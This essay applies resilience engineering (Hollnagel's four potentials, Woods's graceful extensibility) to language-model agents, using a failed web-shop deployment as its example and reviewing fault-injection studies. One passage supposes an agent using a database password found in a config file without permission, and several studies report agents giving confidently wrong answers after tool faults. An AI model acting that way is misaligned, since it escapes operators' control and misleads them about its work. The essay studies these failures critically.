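# Can AI agents monitor, anticipate, respond and learn? Resilience engineering applied to language-model agents

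## The four resilience potentials and what an AI agent consists of

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety research that studies how organizations and technical systems keep working when events go beyond what their designers planned for. It took shape in the early 2000s, largely through the work of Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, and others have since applied it to hospitals, railways, air traffic control and road haulage. More recently, some researchers have turned to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task over many steps, issuing commands and reading the results. Such an agent will eventually meet a situation that nobody prepared it for. Whether it copes by itself or the people and companies around it cope for it depends partly on how one defines resilience and partly on what one counts as part of the agent.

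Resilience engineering began as a criticism of relying on hindsight to improve safety. After an accident, a company investigates and takes steps to prevent the same accident from happening again. Woods and Hollnagel observe in *Resilience Engineering Concepts* that this habit has dominated both research and practice. But the number of past accidents is a poor guide to how a system will handle the next surprise. A plant with a clean record may be good at coping, or it may not have faced anything difficult yet. Leveson (2026) makes a similar point in *Safety-III*, although she rejects most of Hollnagel's programme. She argues that after a period without losses, people conclude that the risk has fallen when only their perception of it has changed, and that the resulting overconfidence can raise the risk.

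Hollnagel (2010), in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, defines resilience as the ability of a system to adjust how it works before, during or after a disturbance, so that it can sustain its required operations in both expected and unexpected conditions. He adds that resilience is something an organization does rather than something it has. It can therefore be observed only while the work goes on, and it may lapse. This is why he later writes of "potentials". In *RAG*, a chapter of his book *Safety-II in Practice*, he warns that an organization will not always realize its potentials when the need arises.

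Hollnagel's definition of resilience has widened. In 2006 the field's first book described resilience as keeping or regaining a stable state after a mishap or under continuous stress. By 2010 the definition referred to sustained operations instead of a stable state, and *Resilience Engineering*, Hollnagel's web page, includes responding to opportunities as well as disturbances. A test of whether an agent recovers from an error therefore covers the 2006 definition but little of what the later ones added.

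### The four potentials in one failed deployment

Hollnagel divides resilience into four potentials: to respond, monitor, anticipate and learn. Suppose a company lets a coding agent edit its software, run tests and release new versions of its web shop. The agent releases a change to the payment service, but the release stops halfway. The database has already moved to a new layout, the new code crashes when it starts, and customers' payments begin to fail.

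The potential to respond concerns what is happening now and what to do about it. According to Hollnagel, an organization must detect that something has happened, recognize it, judge it important enough to act on, know how and when to act, and have the resources to do so. Restoring the old code, the obvious remedy for the coding agent, would leave the shop broken because that code cannot read the new database layout. To respond well, the agent has to notice this, drop its original task, and either reverse the database change or repair the new code. It also needs permission to change the database, which it may not have.

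Monitoring means knowing what to look for. Hollnagel wants leading indicators, which are reliable signs of what is about to happen, because lagging indicators reveal a problem only after the fact. Failed payments are a lagging indicator. Comparing the number of database records converted so far with the number expected might have revealed the problem before any customer did. Monitoring also covers the system's own performance, so the agent should periodically check that the version it believes is live actually is.

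Anticipating means asking what to expect beyond the current operation. Before the release, somebody might have asked what would happen if it stopped between the database step and the code step, and written a script to undo the database step. Somebody looking further ahead might notice that the database supplier plans to withdraw a feature next year. Hollnagel says that anticipating goes beyond ordinary risk assessment because it includes changing demands, resources and constraints, and that it needs an explicit model of the organization and its surroundings. If a prediction turns out wrong, the effort spent on it is wasted.

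Learning concerns what has happened. According to Hollnagel, if behavior hasn't changed, there has probably been no learning. The company has learned something if next month's release changes the database and the code in separate steps, but not if it only files an incident report. Learning requires frequent opportunities, events that resemble one another, and a way to confirm that the lesson was learned, so rare accidents are hard to learn from. Since work goes right far more often than it goes wrong, Hollnagel also recommends that organizations study their ordinary successes.

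These potentials depend on one another. *Defining the boundaries and operational concepts of resilience* gives the example of an organization that cannot respond properly to emerging risks because it fails to monitor for them. Hollnagel's web page ranks systems by the potentials they combine. A system that only monitors and responds will always be surprised, and it survives only as long as it can finish each response before the next event arrives. Learning lets it correct what it looks for and what it does, and anticipation lets it act before an event. He ranks highest the systems that also foresee how the world will react to their own changes. Under this ranking, a coding agent that quickly restores the payment service after the same failure every month is "not really resilient".

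### The Resilience Assessment Grid and its critics

Hollnagel turned the potentials into a questionnaire, which he first called the Resilience Analysis Grid and later the Resilience Assessment Grid, or RAG. People who know the organization answer a set of questions for each potential, such as how the organization establishes that its indicators are valid and how many years ahead it looks. They choose among six grades, from "excellent" down to "missing", which means no capability, and are supposed to grade how the organization typically works, not its latest accidents. Hollnagel's lecture slides *Resilience Engineering* (2010) split the potential to respond into ten items, including the list of events for which a response is ready, the threshold that triggers the response, its speed, how long the organization can sustain it in full, and the rule for going back to normal. The grades form a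 profile for each potential on a radar chart. The profile describes the organization at one time, so the organization has to repeat the exercise.

The generic questions also need rewriting for each organization. *The application of resilience assessment grid in healthcare*, a review of studies that used the method, describes the four potentials as proxy measures and notes that users do not usually apply the grid to compare organizations. This is a reason for caution about using it to rank AI agents by resilience.

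*Measuring Resilience Potentials* (2020) adapted the questions in Hollnagel's grid into a 29-item survey for an Australian road transport company, and 15 of the 26 middle managers who received it returned it. They could answer yes, no or unknown. The share of yes answers was 83.3% for learning, 77% for responding, 52.9% for anticipating and 41.3% for monitoring. Because 57.8% of the answers on monitoring were "unknown", the low share of yes answers does not show that the company monitored badly. The survey recorded what the managers believed about their company, and the researchers did not check the results against how the company later coped with a disruption.

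Hollnagel also claims in the 2010 slides that a system lacking any one of the four abilities is not resilient, even if it excels at some of the others. The balance can vary, since a fire brigade needs quick response more than foresight while a business may need foresight more, but all four must be present. The slides illustrate this with hypothetical profiles and offer no measurements. The claim follows fairly naturally from how the potentials depend on one another, but it is more a stipulation about what "resilient" means than a finding.

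Some of the sharper doubts about the potentials come from within the field. In *Defining adaptive capacity in healthcare*, Anderson, Ross and colleagues find that the potentials are under-specified and have had few empirical tests, and that most of the evidence for their importance comes from emergency departments. They describe a clinician who expects a patient to need certain therapies during the day because earlier patients did. It is unclear whether this is anticipation in Hollnagel's sense or whether the term applies only to the whole organization. The same difficulty arises with the coding agent. A script to undo the database step could count as anticipation or as part of being ready to respond, so two raters could grade the same agent differently without either misreading the definitions.

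Leveson criticizes the vocabulary. Hollnagel argued in 2010 that a thing cannot go right and wrong at the same time, so that as more goes right, less must go wrong. She replies that a chemical plant can meet its daily quota and poison its surroundings on the same day. Her counterexample seems to refute that argument, and software has similar cases, such as a release that goes live on schedule with a security hole in it. Cooper (2022), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, denies that resilience is a property of systems at all and finds no peer-reviewed evidence that resilience engineering and its offshoots improve safety performance. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) reports complaints that the field adds hardly anything to the older theory of high reliability organizations. The four potentials are still a useful list of places to look, but these criticisms mean that a grade on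 the grid has far less authority than a validated measurement.

### The parts of an agent

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold. The model is a trained network. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine what output it produces for a given input, and these normally stay fixed while the model is in use. On its own, the model can only take in text (and often images) and produce text. The scaffold is the software around the model. It sends the model instructions, a description of the available tools and the record of the work so far. The model's output names a tool and what to do with it, for example a command to run the tests. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the record and sends the record back to the model. This loop continues until the model's output ends the task or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps, time or money. A run from the first instruction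 to the stop is called an episode.

The context window limits how much text the model can take into account at once. In a long episode the record can outgrow the window, and the scaffold then has to drop or summarize the older part. If this removes the line showing that the database layout has already changed, the model continues without that fact. Only the changes that the agent made in the outside world carry over to the next episode, unless the scaffold includes a memory, which is a store of notes that the agent writes in one episode and can read in another.

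The operator and the developer also matter, though neither is part of the program. The operator is whoever puts the agent to work, in this case the company with the web shop. It writes the agent's instructions, sets its permissions, and employs the engineer who is on call for payment failures. The developer is the company that trained the model. It can change the model's weights, usually by releasing a new version.

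The idea of giving computer systems abilities like Hollnagel's four potentials predates language-model agents. *On Resilient Behaviors in Computational Systems and Environments* (2015) gives a system five "resilience organs": one perceives change, one works out its consequences, one plans a defense, one carries out the plan, and one stores experience to improve the other four. The scheme comes from autonomic computing, the study of self-managing computer systems, and unlike the RAG, it is used to compare systems with each other. The fifth organ is hard to reproduce in an agent built on a language model. The model's fixed weights don't change with experience, so the improvement has to come through a memory, the operator or the developer.

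### Levels of analysis and the problem of transfer

A potential can therefore exist at several levels. Within one episode, the model can read the error message, inspect the database, choose a remedy and consider what the remedy might break. It can also learn in a limited sense, by not repeating a failed command while the failure remains in the context window. An agent with memory can carry a note about the database into next month's release, if it retrieves the note and acts on it then. The deployment, which includes the agent and the operator's staff, procedures and other software, may have abilities that the agent lacks. For example, it may include an engineer with the database password, an alarm that does not depend on the agent, or a rule against releases on Friday evenings. The developer is the slowest to act, but it may see failures from many operators, if they share their records,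 and can train a later model with those failures in mind.

Anderson and colleagues describe similar levels of resilience in healthcare, which they take from the safety researcher Carl Macrae. Situated resilience handles an unexpected event with the skills and tools available, structural resilience redesigns those tools and practices, and systemic resilience reforms how an industry produces and organizes them. Restoring the payment service tonight is situated, rewriting the release procedure is structural, and changing how developers test their agents, or how regulators inspect them, would be systemic. Decisions at one level can also help or hinder adaptive capacity (the readiness to adjust how one works to fit a changed situation) at the levels below. For example, an operator that denies the agent access to the database limits what it can do tonight, though the restriction may be wise. Anderson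 and colleagues concede that research has not yet explained these links well.

Hollnagel defined the potentials for organizations, so applying them to a lone agent is risky. Some items on the grid transfer easily, such as what triggers a response, how fast it comes and when it stops. Others fit badly, such as how many people stand ready or how many years ahead the planning reaches. An agent without memory cannot itself learn from one episode to the next, so its grade for lasting learning is "missing". Under Hollnagel's 2010 rule, it is therefore not resilient, however well it recovers from errors, and no test is needed to decide this. That verdict is of little use to the web shop, because its engineers may do the learning well.

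Researchers can still learn something by measuring the agent alone. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) tested ten agent systems on 400 simulated household tasks. Among other things, it measured recovery cost, which is the extra effort an agent spends getting back on course after a disruption, relative to the work that remained. Two of the systems, Reflexion and CoPAL, succeeded about equally often, at 56.3% and 55.8%, but their recovery costs differed by a factor of 4.8. Success rates don't show that difference, and neither would an accident count. The paper also introduced a measure of graceful extensibility, Woods's term for stretching performance at the edge of competence. It didn't measure sustained adaptability, another of Woods's ideas, because that is harder to observe during execution, so it leaves out most of what Hollnagel means by learning.

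The boundary between agent and organization also shifts as problems accumulate. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026) tested two models in 120 simulated runs of healthcare tasks, adding technical, human and staffing problems in three stages. The number of action plans that left the core of the task to a person rose from none of 120 under light challenge to 54 under medium challenge and 88 under heavy challenge. Part of this rise comes from the design, because the later stages deliberately removed control, resources and ways to recover. The agents also only wrote plans, which no real nurse had to act on. The counts therefore don't show how often agents hand work over in a real clinic. But in most runs under heavy challenge, grading the agent's response would mean grading a plan that relied on a person to complete the core of the task.

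It is also unclear who should fill in the questionnaire. Managers answer for a company, though not always well. Bai and colleagues had their agents complete a standard workload questionnaire, and the average score rose from 29.4 out of 100 under light challenge to 65.9 under heavy challenge. But only 7 of 720 passages of the agents' free text contained language of strain. The researchers treat the scores as structured output, not as evidence of experience. An agent's report on its own condition seems to depend a good deal on how the question is asked, so anyone using the RAG would need to check the agent's answers against its behavior.

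One alternative is to rate the person and the AI together. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) proposes this for safety tests because a shared workflow fails only when both miss the same hazard. In its example, a human researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%. If their misses are independent, both overlook 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of the hazards. If the assistant misses everything the researcher misses, 20% of hazards still go unnoticed, the same as without the assistant. The web shop cannot tell from the 70% alone which case it is in. The calculation also makes the strong assumption that the engineer keeps checking as carefully as before the agent arrived.

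*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues more firmly that resilience cannot be purely technical, and that systems that leave people out for efficiency risk drifting from their original purpose. That may well be right about present agents, but the four potentials require only that each ability be present somewhere in the system, whether a person or a program supplies it. In the failed deployment, one can check for each ability by finding out whether the agent or an alarm noticed the crash, who could repair the database, whether anyone had written the undo script beforehand, and whether the next release went differently.

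## Graceful extensibility: what happens at the edge of competence

Hollnagel's four potentials list abilities to look for, but they don't measure how much room a system has left at a given moment or describe what happens when that room runs out. David Woods has worked mainly on that problem. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) starts from the competence envelope, the range of situations a system handles well with its existing plans, skills and resources. Every system eventually meets an event at or beyond the edge of its envelope. If performance then drops rapidly, the system is brittle. The opposite of brittleness is graceful extensibility, the ability to carry on past the edge by bringing in new resources, responses, relationships or priorities. The edge may be sharp or blurred, it can move, and the people in charge are often overconfident about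 where it lies.

*Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, a set of lecture slides by Woods, presents the trading firm Knight Capital as a case of runaway automation. Within 45 minutes, 212 events in its systems had set off 4 million more, and nobody managed to keep up with the program. The firm ended up owning 397 million shares worth $6.65 billion, lost $484 million and went out of business. When a software failure is less drastic, people usually stretch the system to cope. *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), a post on the software resilience blog Surfing Complexity, says that operators who face a completely new kind of failure have to improvise and change the system while it runs.

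### Four meanings of resilience

*Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience* (Woods, 2015) distinguishes four meanings of "resilience". Rebound is returning to the earlier state after a shock. Robustness is the ability to absorb disturbances, and *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2022) limits it to disturbances that the designers have modeled well. Graceful extensibility concerns how a system handles surprise at the edge of its competence. Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adapting through repeated cycles of change. Surfing Complexity's *Plus c’est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021) contrasts it with systems that adapt to their surroundings at first but collapse later, when some feature of those surroundings changes.

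Eisenberg's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* illustrates the concepts with a power grid. Composite poles that survive a storm make the grid robust, and repair crews let it rebound. Backup generators extend it during a blackout, and microgrids let it serve new purposes. These qualities can conflict, since a composite pole that breaks is harder to replace than a wooden one.

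The hospital generators could equally be an example of robustness, since a hospital that buys a generator has already anticipated a blackout. In *Essential Characteristics of Resilience*, Woods wants to reserve the word "resilience" for disruptions that a system's existing ways of adapting can't cover. Whether an event qualifies therefore depends on what someone had prepared for, and a company and its language-model agent may be prepared for different events. In the web shop's failed release, nobody at the company had planned for a stop between the database step and the code step, but the model's training text probably contains many accounts of half-finished database changes, so the same failure could be fairly routine for the agent. Other events can be routine for the company but unfamiliar to the agent.

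### Two assumptions and ten statements

Woods's theory of graceful extensibility, set out in 2018, rests on the assumptions that resources are always finite and that change continues. Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020) concedes that both sound banal, but adds that people often ignore them when designing systems. An operator ignores the first by giving an agent only the budget that an average task needs, and the second by testing the agent once and assuming that the result still holds after a payment provider changes its interface.

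Woods uses these assumptions to derive ten statements about "units". A unit is anything that adapts in pursuit of goals, so it can be a person, a team, a company or a program.

Three of the statements concern saturation, which occurs when a unit has used up its range of responses while demands continue. A unit's capacity to adapt is finite. Events will fall outside its range, and a unit that cannot respond to them is brittle. Every unit therefore needs a way to extend its range when demands threaten to exhaust it. Woods connects these statements through capacity for maneuver, the range of responses a unit has left, given present and coming demands. A coding agent that has tried two of its three possible repairs without success has lost most of its capacity for maneuver, even if the third works.

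The next three deal with networks. No single unit has a wide enough range to manage the risk of saturation alone, so units have to coordinate. Neighboring units can widen or narrow each other's range. The web shop's engineer widens the agent's range by approving a database change, and a security team narrows it by withdrawing a password. Units put pressure on one another as they pursue their own goals, and each changes its trade-offs in response. If the sales department insists that the shop stay open all evening, the agent cannot take the payment page offline for a careful repair.

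The other four statements describe constraints that units can work around but never remove. A unit performs differently near saturation than far from it, so it needs a base capacity for ordinary variation and an extended capacity for surprise. These two capacities compete for resources. Every unit has a particular place in the network. The view from any one place reveals some things and hides others, though units can partly overcome this limit by comparing views. Finally, a unit usually misjudges its own capacity and its neighbors', and only continuing effort makes its estimates more accurate.

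The competition between base and extended capacity probably matters most to a company that deploys agents. Woods (2018) argues in *Resilience is a Verb* that as systems grow and become more optimized, their average performance improves, but large collapses make up a growing share of their failures. An operator that trims the agent's budget and removes tools it rarely uses will see cheaper releases every week, but it will have cut resources the agent would have used when a release stops halfway. Woods argues that such failures don't end in disaster more often because people step in. They do this so smoothly that distant managers don't see how difficult the work is, so the operator may conclude that it can do without those people too.

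### Putting a number on capacity for maneuver

Woods wants engineers to measure the risk of saturation, which he defines by comparing the range of response that remains with the range that present and coming demands require. He gives no formula. One usable simplification is to list the resources on which the responses depend, subtract the expected demand from what remains of each, and look at the scarcest. Minutes and dollars don't compare directly, so it helps to divide each difference by the demand:

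M = the smallest value of (Rᵢ − Dᵢ) / Dᵢ

Rᵢ is the amount of resource i that remains, and Dᵢ is the amount that the rest of the job will probably need. If M is 0.5, the unit has 50% more of its scarcest resource than it needs. If M is zero, the unit has no slack. Below zero, it will saturate unless it finds more resources or changes the plan.

For an agent, the resources include space in the context window, time, money, permissions, options it hasn't tried, and access to help. Suppose the web shop's agent has just learned that the old code can't read the new database layout. The figures below are invented. Tokens are the word fragments developers use to measure the length of a model's text.

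| Resource | Remaining | Probable need | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | 60,000 tokens | 40,000 tokens | 0.5 |
| Time before the evening rush | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.5 |
| Money | $9 | $3 | 2 |
| Permission to change the database | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Untried repairs | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Engineers on call | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent has the budget for three such repairs but cannot carry out any of them because it lacks one permission, which makes its smallest margin −1. If the on-call engineer grants that permission, the smallest margin rises to zero and the repair can go ahead, though a second failure that also needed the engineer would have to wait.

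Taking the strict minimum can understate how much room is left, because resources can partly replace one another. For example, money can buy a model with a larger context window. Options are also hard to count, since four ways of restarting the same broken program are closer to one option than to four. A more serious problem is that expected demand is a guess, and surprises tend to make it wrong. An agent that has mistaken the crash for a typing error will estimate five minutes of remaining work and calculate a comfortable margin. A high value of M is therefore only weak reassurance, although a low value is still a good reason for alarm.

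### Why a lone agent cannot have enough

In his slides, Woods claims that a single unit at high risk of saturation must have some graceful extensibility of its own, or it is too brittle to survive. He adds that it cannot have enough by itself, because its resources are finite and it is under pressure to work faster, better and cheaper. He calls this a "strong constraint on algorithms/automation".

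The argument for the second claim is that a unit's range is finite and the world keeps producing events outside it, so the unit will eventually need capacity from somewhere else. This seems right, but it proves more than Woods needs, because a network of units is also finite and so doesn't have enough range either. Neighbors add a different kind of range. The engineer is useful to the agent because she has a database password and remembers last year's outage, neither of which the agent would gain from a larger budget.

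The claim also doesn't settle how soon a lone unit will run out of capacity. An agent that meets an event beyond its range once in ten years may suit the web shop, as long as the failure does little harm. A hospital would want such failures to be rarer. It is also not always clear where one unit ends. If an agent can start copies of itself, the copies add context and working time, but they run on the same weights, so they presumably share many of the original's blind spots. They also have no extra permissions unless the operator grants some.

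For anyone who deploys a single agent, the practical question is mostly when it should ask for help. Woods's slides include a lesson from urban firefighting: a commander who waits until the need is definite before requesting more crews has waited too long. Fire departments therefore keep a tactical reserve and try to avoid committing everyone at once. An agent that reports trouble only when it reaches its spending limit is like a commander who has already committed every crew. It may have no context left to explain what it tried, which leaves the engineer to start from an unfamiliar, half-repaired system. A better design would have the scaffold request help while some margin remains, say when M falls below 0.5. An agent can also ask too often. If it calls the engineer about every odd line in a log, it has hardly any extensibility of its own and uses up the engineer's.

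Helping also uses the helper's own limited resources. In his 2018 essay, Woods describes reciprocity, in which one unit gives up some of its resources now and trusts that the other will do the same when their roles reverse. He warns that units judged only on their own performance stop doing this. An engineer whose manager counts only her own finished tickets has little reason to answer the agent's request quickly, so an operator that relies on her help should set aside time for her to give it.

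The theory leaves open whether a unit may take the capacity it needs without permission. If the agent had found the database password in a configuration file and used it, it would have extended its range, but the operator would still have good reason to treat this as a breach. Woods comes closest to the issue when he discusses initiative. He wants organizations to push initiative down to the people who act, because pressure to follow the plan leaves them helpless when the plan fails, but also to guide it, because undirected initiative fragments the work. The operator should therefore decide how much initiative an agent has, and more extensibility isn't always better.

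### Which statements could turn out to be false

Several of the ten statements that Woods calls proto-theorems hold almost by definition. The claim that every unit's capacity is finite repeats his first assumption. The claim that surprises will continue follows fairly directly from his two assumptions together, and a record without surprises doesn't count against it, because Woods can always reply that the surprise has yet to come. It is also hard to imagine an observation that would refute the claim that no position in a network gives a view of everything. Such statements can still be useful reminders to a designer, but experiments with agents will not confirm or refute them.

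In its strong form, the idea of graceful extensibility is that a system must be able to stretch at its boundaries to stay viable in the long run (abstract of a plenary lecture by Woods, published by the control-engineering society IEEE CSS). If researchers infer that ability from a system's survival, no evidence could disprove the claim. But Woods defines adaptive capacity as existing before the events that call on it, so researchers could test the claim by measuring that capacity first, predicting which systems will cope, and then disturbing them.

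Other statements can be tested in the same way. If base and extended capacity compete, then agents tuned to finish ordinary tasks efficiently should collapse more often on unfamiliar ones than agents left with some slack. If the tuned agents handle both kinds of task equally well, Woods is wrong about that trade-off, at least for agents. To test his claim that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realize, an experimenter could ask an agent and its operator at intervals how many more steps the job will take, and compare their answers with the outcome. Varying how soon the engineer replies would test the influence of neighbors.

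The evidence for graceful extensibility so far comes mainly from case studies. Woods cites studies of emergency departments, intensive care, space missions and military surprise, and compares cases in which people built up graceful extensibility with cases in which it was exhausted and failure followed. These studies describe in rich detail how people cope, but researchers who choose cases whose outcomes they already know can attribute success to extensibility and failure to brittleness with little risk of being contradicted. Agents allow controlled experiments that emergency departments do not, since a researcher can stop the same release at the same point a hundred times and change only the budget.

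### An attempt to measure it in household agents

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System*, the study of ten household agents, measures resilience in three of Woods's four senses. The agents navigate a simulated home and move or carry objects. The researchers disturb the physical surroundings, the state of objects or the wording of the instructions, and compare each disturbed run with undisturbed runs at the same stage of the same kind of task.

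Recovery cost, their measure of rebound, covers the steps from the moment an agent leaves its normal course to the moment it returns to acceptable progress. In simplified notation:

C = (1/W) × Σ (dₜ / nₜ) × gₜ

For each step t, dₜ is the time the step took and nₜ is the time it normally takes. The weight gₜ grows with three kinds of excess over undisturbed runs: extra planning and perception, extra movement and retries, and accumulated risk or lost progress. The sum is divided by W, the amount of work that normally remains at the point where the disturbance began, so a detour near the end of a task counts more than the same detour at the start.

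For stability, the researchers first compute a score ℓ for how erratic a run is, which rises when the estimated value of the agent's situation jumps about from step to step. They then take the largest change in that score relative to the size of the disturbance:

β = the largest value of |ℓ(disturbed) − ℓ(undisturbed)| / size of disturbance

Although they call β "policy stability", a high value means that the agent is unstable.

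Stress capacity is their indicator of graceful extensibility. They raise the severity of stress, λ, on a scale from 0 to 1 and compute five ratios at each level, for task progress, completed parts of the task, recovery cost, stability and safety. Each ratio compares the result with a minimum standard, so that a value below 1 means the agents missed it. The margin is the average of the k worst ratios, minus 1:

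M(λ) = (r₁ + … + rₖ)/k − 1

The stress capacity is the highest λ at which this margin is still zero or more. The researchers also compute a stricter version for individual runs, using only the worst ratio. This version has the same form as the scarcest-resource calculation for the web shop, but the researchers are measuring how well a run went, whereas capacity for maneuver concerns what the agent has left to draw on.

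Among successful runs, physical disturbance raised the average recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3. Differences between methods were just as large.

| Method | Success rate | Recovery cost | Instability (β) | Stress capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |
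| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 |
| CycleVLA | 22.2% | 35.5 | 0.400 | 0.72 |

Besides the gap in recovery cost between Reflexion and CoPAL, the table shows that no method ranked first on every measure. ReAct had the lowest recovery cost of the ten methods but also one of the lowest success rates, so a low recovery cost does not guarantee that an agent completes its task. CycleVLA failed at nearly four tasks in five but still received a higher stress capacity than Reflexion, so a high stress capacity does not mean that an agent usually completes its task under stress.

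The researchers also modified agents to improve one measure at a time. To improve graceful extensibility, they added a monitor that detects when an agent keeps waiting or repeatedly receives the same feedback, then prompts it to do something productive or stop. Completion under stress rose from 0.833 to 0.917, but recovery cost also rose, from 36.70 to 99.59. A change meant to reduce recovery cost lowered it from 59.11 to 33.73, but completion also fell, from 0.887 to 0.819. This fits Woods's view that gaining extensibility means giving something up. It doesn't test his trade-off between base and extended capacity, because both measures come from disturbed runs and neither shows how the change affects performance under normal conditions.

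Stress capacity mostly does not capture graceful extensibility in Woods's sense. The researchers chose the disturbances and fixed their severity levels in advance, so a higher λ is a larger dose of something they had already modeled. Woods says explicitly that surprise is more than a matter of probability, because a surprising event falls outside the system's model of the world. A preset disturbance may still surprise an agent that has never met it, but the score cannot distinguish that agent from one whose developers prepared it for exactly that disturbance. The study also describes graceful extensibility as a gradual, predictable decline, which engineers usually call graceful degradation. Woods means that a system extends its performance by drawing on something new. The monitor that breaks up a stall gives the agent no new resource, and the score does not specifically reward finding one.

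The study is more convincing as a measure of robustness under graded stress. Even then, an engineer can learn more from the full curve of M(λ) than from stress capacity, the single number taken from it. Two agents can have the same stress capacity even if one collapses just beyond that point and the other declines slowly, a difference Woods calls brittleness. Recovery cost and stability are also among the five ratios used to calculate the margin, so the three measures overlap by construction.

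Comparing every run with undisturbed ones is also a problem because an agent that sensibly takes an unusual route around a blocked door will move and plan more, which raises its recovery cost. The study's stability measure also relies on a language model to rate the agent's progress, the rationality of its actions and its efficiency. Such a judge is probably least reliable when the situation is strange and the right response looks odd, which is when graceful extensibility matters.

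The researchers suggest that resilience is a property of the whole system and not simply a result of the underlying model's size, because the profiles stayed similar when they swapped models. But the three models all have between 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so they barely differ in size, and the comparison provides little evidence about the far larger models behind current commercial agents.

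CoPAL's 0.85 measures how well it handled one set of disturbances in one simulator. The study does not measure sustained adaptability. To do that, researchers would have to follow an agent and its operator through months of new software, new instructions and at least one model replacement, repeating the stress tests along the way.

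## Responding: how agents recover when a step fails

Suppose the web shop's agent asks the payment provider for yesterday's refunds and gets an error instead of a list. The model has to infer the cause from the error message (the address is wrong, the login has expired, the service is busy) and choose a next command that fits. If that command works, the agent should still check that the list covers the whole day before using it. Recovery can fail if the agent misses the error, misreads its cause, repeats a call that cannot succeed, or accepts a result that only looks right.

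Scripted automation handles the same error with branches that programmers wrote beforehand. A typical script sets a time limit on each call, retries failed calls a few times, and has a circuit breaker, which stops calls to a service for a while after repeated failures. If the provider has renamed a field in its interface, retrying the old request never helps, and the script fails unless someone anticipated the change. But the script does the same thing every time, so an engineer can test it in advance.

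*Agency is the New Resilience*, an essay by GitHub Next, a research group at the code-hosting company GitHub, argues that agents bring a new and more flexible resilience. It says an agent can rewrite a rejected request using the error message, search for a file that has moved, or use the information in a response that is technically an error. The essay concludes that an agent's path may vary but that it will predictably reach its goal. It supports this with examples but no measurements.

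Most agents combine both approaches. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists several examples, including a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times with guidance to reflect, and an OpenAI toolkit that turns a tool's failure into a message for the model. The scaffold may therefore be responsible for some recoveries that seem to come from the model. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compared two sizes of one model family in three software setups, across 1,350 combinations of task, fault and setup. When faults were introduced, the larger model kept no larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, and the framework's error handling seemed to matter more than the model's size. However, two models from one family are weak evidence about models in general.

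### What happens when researchers break a tool

Researchers test recovery by making a chosen tool fail at a chosen point, a method called fault injection. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks with simulated tools. Some faults produced an error message, and others returned well-formed but wrong data. Either kind could affect one call or persist. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of four models completed with an ordinary prompt.

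| Model | No fault | Error once | Error every time | Wrong data once | Wrong data every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 22.8 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 42.3 | 18.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's average over the four kinds of fault rose from 21.9% to 42.0% when the prompt warned of tool failures and outlined ways to recover. Zhu and colleagues also computed a recovery rate, the share of encountered faults that an agent handled by retrying, taking another route, or giving up when no route existed. With the warning, the nine models averaged 81% for a single error and 38% for a persistent one. For wrong data, the averages were about 28% and 18%. The persistent faults include 100 tasks with only one possible route, where stopping was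 the correct response, so the 38% includes correct decisions to stop as well as successful workarounds.

Larger models did better, but more at completing fault-free tasks than at recovering from faults. Among six models with published weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 percentage points more success on fault-free tasks and only 4.9 points more recovery. This is a rough correlation, because the models come from different developers and the effect of size can't be separated from that of training.

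Faults appear to do less damage in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), which accounts for how much runs vary without them. The study ran six models on 24 tasks for a total of 1,920 trials, most with a single fault. It counted an agent as recovered if it left the simulated environment in the same state as the same model's fault-free run. Two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time, so comparing faulted runs with a perfect score would overstate the harm from faults. Against the 63.3% baseline, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. The effects of timeouts, renamed parameters and wrong values were within the ordinary variation between runs.

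Kraishan also scored noticing a fault separately from recovering from it. Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. Models with an extra reasoning phase noticed fewer faults than related models without one (by 9.3 points) and changed their plan more often (by 10.4 points), with no net effect on recovery. One weakness of his measure is that an agent could miss a wrong value, carry on, and still count as recovered, because the wrong values never altered the underlying environment.

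Checking an agent's final answer can reveal failures that checking the state of the environment misses. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases, using nine types of fault, and compared each answer with the correct one. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the share of correct answers ranged from 18.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V4. Between 5.5% and 25.9% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. In one, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half of the file's rows.

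| Fault | Correct | Confidently wrong | Reported failure or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Part of the data missing | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

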